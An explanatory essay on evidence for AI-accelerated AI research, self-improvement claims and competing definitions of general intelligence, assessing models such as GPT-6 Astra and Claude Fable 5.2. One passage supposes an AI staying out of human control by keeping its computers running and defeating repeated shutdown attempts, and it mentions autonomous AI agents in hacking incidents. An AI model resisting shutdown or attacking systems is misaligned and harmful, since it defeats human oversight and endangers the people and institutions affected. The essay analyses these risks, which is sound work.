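OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users.

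These figures don't mean that an agent is worth half a researcher. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that changes in their choices may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Infobae also reports that researchers who worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

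Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. It also reports that the company's index of 92 tests had risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because a real speed-up of that size could easily have gone undetected.

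In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no details of how the self-improvement worked and also credited investments from six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

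The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report of 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

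METR acknowledged that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

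"Recursive self-improvement" has also changed meaning in this debate. OpenAI uses it for any process in which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for an AI that designs its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's work meets OpenAI's definition but not the newspaper's. Kavukcuoglu's remark may be compatible with the October report if he meant only that AI now helps develop AI.

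Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI and Google handle much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. Naam's evidence is closer to what Good's argument requires, because it comes from real research work. But the METR report shows that AI can speed up research considerably while people still direct it. Nobody has shown that AI can take over the parts people still do, which an intelligence explosion would require.

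### Superintelligence as an enormous IQ

*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) asks readers to imagine a stretched IQ scale, with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, but warns in capital letters that IQ doesn't work this way.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects to comparing a superintelligence to a person with an IQ of 900. IQ ranks a person against other people. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195. A score of 900 would be 53 standard deviations above the average, and nobody can say what performance it would represent. Miller adds that psychologists use "general intelligence" for the g factor, while the AI debate is about an ability that would help an agent in any domain.

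The picture is misleading because AI systems can be much more uneven than people. Someone who is excellent at one kind of mental work is usually at least decent at others. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* reports that several months after AI solved five of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leading chatbots failed a trick question by telling a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needed to take his car there.

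Someone who gives up the picture of intelligence as IQ can still argue that AI is dangerous. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares performance across domains and doesn't mention IQ. Anyone who uses this definition has to say which domains matter and give evidence about each. An AI that is hopeless at errands could still be superhuman at hacking and planning. The IQ picture can also make AI seem less dangerous than it is, because it leaves out an AI's ability to run as thousands of copies.

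### Being better at everything

Robin Hanson makes a different objection in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. This person would soon be better at business, politics and war, and might take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because people get better at different things in different ways. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is similarly just a name for doing well at mental tasks on average. He expects machines to surpass people at nearly all these tasks eventually, but doubts that one small project could suddenly overtake everyone else.

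The parody is a good answer to the claim that intelligence must be a single thing that a machine could increase, just because it has a single name. It is less effective against an argument about AI research, because designing AI is a specific activity and a better training method can improve a model in many domains at once.

Hanson's doubt that a single project could pull far ahead of the others is harder to answer. Several companies now report that AI helps them build AI, and according to Xataka, Google had fallen behind in August but was back among the leaders by November. So far this looks more like several companies competing closely than one leaving the rest behind, though a lead that grows with each generation of AI might also start small.

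### Harmless because it isn't "really" intelligent

A change of meaning can also make AI look safer than it is. The author of Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* recalls studying machine learning around 2007 and thinking that AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" and not intelligence. Some people go further and conclude that such programs can't be dangerous:

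- This system isn't really intelligent.
- Only an intelligent system can do serious harm.
- Therefore this system can't do serious harm.

People usually defend the claim that the system isn't intelligent by pointing out that it doesn't understand anything, isn't conscious or fails at simple tasks outside its training. They defend the claim that only something intelligent can do serious harm by pointing out that doing damage takes skill. If "intelligent" means "conscious" in both claims, the second is false, because a virus can kill millions of people without being conscious. If it means "competent at the tasks that cause the harm", the system may well be intelligent.

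For example, a program can find flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them without being able to play chess, hold a conversation or explain what a hospital is. The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026. One can take these incidents seriously without believing that general AI has arrived. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk, yet they warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly.

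How much competence an AI needs to do harm depends on the harm. Defrauding pensioners takes persuasive writing and a way to receive the money. To stay out of human control for years, an AI would probably have to keep its computers running, pay for electricity and defeat repeated attempts to shut it down. A successful break-in at a hospital is therefore good evidence that a system can do serious harm, but weak evidence that it could take over.

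## Judging whether present AI systems are generally intelligent

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that large language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Whether or not they are right, an AI system can do serious harm without being generally intelligent.

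### The argument from breadth and depth

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every domain, work like a human brain or surpass people.

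Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the university. The first roughly matches the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second tier requires expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several domains. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers.

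The last step is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. We attribute general intelligence to other people because it best explains how we see them solve problems and hear them talk, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand algebra. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

Chen and colleagues answer several objections by arguing that critics ask more of machines than of people. They compare the falsehoods that models state to people's false memories. They argue that models' lack of bodies doesn't rule out intelligence, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. Models also rarely act until someone gives them a task, but Chen and colleagues argue that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Critics also say that models have no picture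 of the world behind their words. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

Models also need far more examples to learn than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is a good answer if intelligence is competence, but François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently an agent learns. By his definition, the faster learner would be more intelligent, other things being equal.

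### What the critics dispute

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, argues that success on benchmarks doesn't entail general intelligence. Benchmarks test narrow skills without much real-world context, and developers increasingly train models on similar material. Quite different processes can also produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that had people in them and succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly.

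Their best evidence comes from a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models tended to give a confident answer. This weakens the analogy between people's false memories and models' false statements, because a person who makes mistakes but knows when to doubt themselves is easier to rely on.

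The economic evidence in the reply is less convincing, because productivity depends on how AI is used as well as on how capable it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But firms take time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and even a brilliant graduate adds nothing to productivity if nobody hires them.

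The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that behaviour alone doesn't show intelligence. In principle, a big enough table pairing every possible typed question with a good answer would pass any written test without being intelligent. So it matters how a system produces its answers. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations.

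Maudlin is right that a system's origin is relevant evidence. But there are far more possible hundred-word questions than any computer could store, so a model that answers new ones well can't just be looking up stored answers. Maudlin also takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

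### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Marcus has called language models "broad but shallow", whereas Chen and colleagues think they have depth. Researchers can investigate this by testing whether a model can still solve familiar problems after slight changes, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can use what it knows in a new domain.

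The dispute about autonomy is mostly about what "intelligent" means, so more experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in response to novel situations. Chen and colleagues agree that current models don't form independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires doing so.

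The dispute over whether general intelligence requires a body is similar. Daniel Story points out in the same discussion that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call the demand for a body a human-centred bias. Whether catching a ball counts as a cognitive task depends on the range of tasks one has chosen. Chen and colleagues also assume that humans are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun denies this, so he could reject their conclusion without disputing any test results.

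The blog post *Turing cycles* accuses Chen and colleagues of slipping between two questions. They argue that models have general intelligence, but then use the term "artificial general intelligence", which many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence". Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, so the slip doesn't weaken their argument, but readers who accept it could still wrongly infer that the machines of science fiction have arrived. The post also calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so in its view the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

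### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, published in October 2025, tries to remove much of this ambiguity. It defines an AGI as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, using tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a tester might ask the model to summarize a story it read the day before.

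| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A model with a large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can reread a whole project whenever it needs a fact. This makes up for poor long-term memory, but it takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Similarly, a model that looks facts up online may appear to remember them reliably.

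A total can hide weaknesses too. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, one very low score could drag down the whole result. GPT-5 would then score 0 instead of 57, but raising its memory storage score from 0 to 1 out of 10 would lift the result to 49. Neither method is obviously correct, and Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the whole profile.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system that performs only when prompted can qualify. The definition's website gives scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile is now out of date. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher when it ran as an agent, particularly on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks.

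### Proving theorems and doing open-ended research

AI performance has changed most in mathematics since then. Latent Space reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best models.

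In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

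The proof undermines part of the reply to Chen and colleagues. In that reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down earlier AI proofs because some of the problems were merely obscure and the models mostly recombined known techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, and even if the proof turns out to combine known techniques, mathematicians had failed to find that combination for 167 years. Claude has arguably reached Chen and colleagues' third tier in mathematics, though a person guided it part of the way.

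A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and answers to FrontierMath's problems can be marked right or wrong. Much other work has no such check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at verifiable tasks and at open-ended ones.

Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, but when the unpublished papers' authors reviewed the two papers it wrote, they firmly rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

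The agent's initial ideas were good and resembled the researchers' own, but it abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both runs ended with time left and over half the model budget unspent. Other AI tools reviewed the work and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

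Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The originals took months, so a good researcher with only six days might also have been rejected, although that researcher would probably have used all six. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of two of the researchers, acknowledges that their known scepticism about rapid self-improvement could have influenced the work. It also says the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on early conclusions.

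The study is good evidence of a gap in the summer of 2026, but a single measurement can't show that the gap is growing. Both models have more capable successors, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### What success in mathematics shows about other fields

Shortly after Alpöge announced the proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that AI could soon vastly outperform the best humans in "nearly every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The proof supports his warning only to the extent that a model with general ability would be more likely to produce such a proof than a model whose ability is mostly mathematical.

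Suppose someone thinks an AI system's ability is equally likely to be general or mostly mathematical, and gives the system a 2% chance of producing a particular proof if the ability is general and a 1% chance otherwise. If the system produces the proof, the odds become two to one that the ability is general. If the proof was equally likely either way, the odds don't change, however astonishing the proof is. Because mathematics is easy to check, developers can train models on it intensively, which makes a mostly mathematical ability more plausible in a model than in a person.

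Some of the skills needed for a long proof, such as keeping track of a complicated argument and noticing mistakes, must be useful elsewhere. They should help most in fields where work can be checked in similar ways, such as programming. It is less clear that they help a model decide which questions are worth asking or when the evidence is good enough, and the rejected papers failed largely on such judgements. Factor analyses don't remove this doubt, because developers' work on many skills at once could by itself make models' scores rise together.

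GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a good example of uneven ability. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. According to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same. That is impressive, but someone who relies on a single answer still has to check it.

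### An assessment of Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also from November 2026, is among the most capable public models. This assessment uses the "competent" level defined by Morris and colleagues, which compares a system with the median skilled adult. It is stricter than Chen and colleagues' standard because it also requires learning new skills. The assessment covers intellectual work on a computer that takes a person between a few minutes and a week.

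Fable covers much of that range. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking it to turn a small keyboard with lights into a games console. Fable found out how the keyboard worked by reading the code of two apps, then wrote six playable games. When Mollick asked for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming public projects. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. This is open-ended work, but the plan and sample issues don't show that anyone will pay for the newsletter.

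The results are uneven. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark and 51.4% on one for business workflows. We can't conclude that Fable is better at programming, because the second test may be harder. Comparisons with rivals are more informative. Fable beat GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at programming, but Gemini did slightly better on business workflows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. None of these results measure Fable against skilled people, which the definition requires. Mollick makes that comparison informally and finds that Fable is often as good as an expert but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

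Fable did nearly as well as the human standard on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when run with Anthropic's own settings, which is strong evidence that it learns within a session. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that it also controls robots better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Robots are outside the chosen range, but this suggests that some of Fable's ability carries over to new domains.

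Evidence that Fable learns on the job over weeks or months is much weaker. Todd wrote in early 2026 that models couldn't learn from experience that exceeded their context window, which held about a week's worth. Fable has since spent eight days building an operating system that boots on a laptop. This shows that it can keep a long project going, perhaps by relying on saved files, but not that it was a better programmer on the eighth day than on the first.

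Tools and copies account for some of these successes. For the operating system, Fable coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock, so the result measures the competence of a large team. The robot results are easier to credit to the model. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable scored 64.9%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8% and Fable 5.1 27.6%. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that the rival models used the same harness, so better software around the model shouldn't explain Fable's lead over Astra.

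Fable probably meets the definition for clearly specified tasks that take a person a few hours. For longer, open-ended work, the evidence is mixed, and nothing here shows that Fable retains new skills as a human employee would. So the evidence doesn't quite establish that it meets the definition across the whole range of tasks.

### The same facts under other definitions

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Fable 5.2 |
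|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with expert-level depth in several domains | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" | Median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning | Not quite shown |
| Mollick | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities | Probably not, because of memory |
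| OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No |

Chollet's definition isn't in the table because it measures intelligence by degree.

AI company leaders don't always apply their company's own definition of AGI. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived when GPT-6 Astra came out, although few people would claim that Astra meets OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

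New evidence would affect some verdicts more than others. If Fable worked in an office for six months and steadily improved from its coworkers' corrections, that would remove the main doubt about whether it meets Morris and colleagues' definition, and would probably raise its memory score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would still answer yes. OpenAI's definition would still require Fable to outperform people in most other valuable work.
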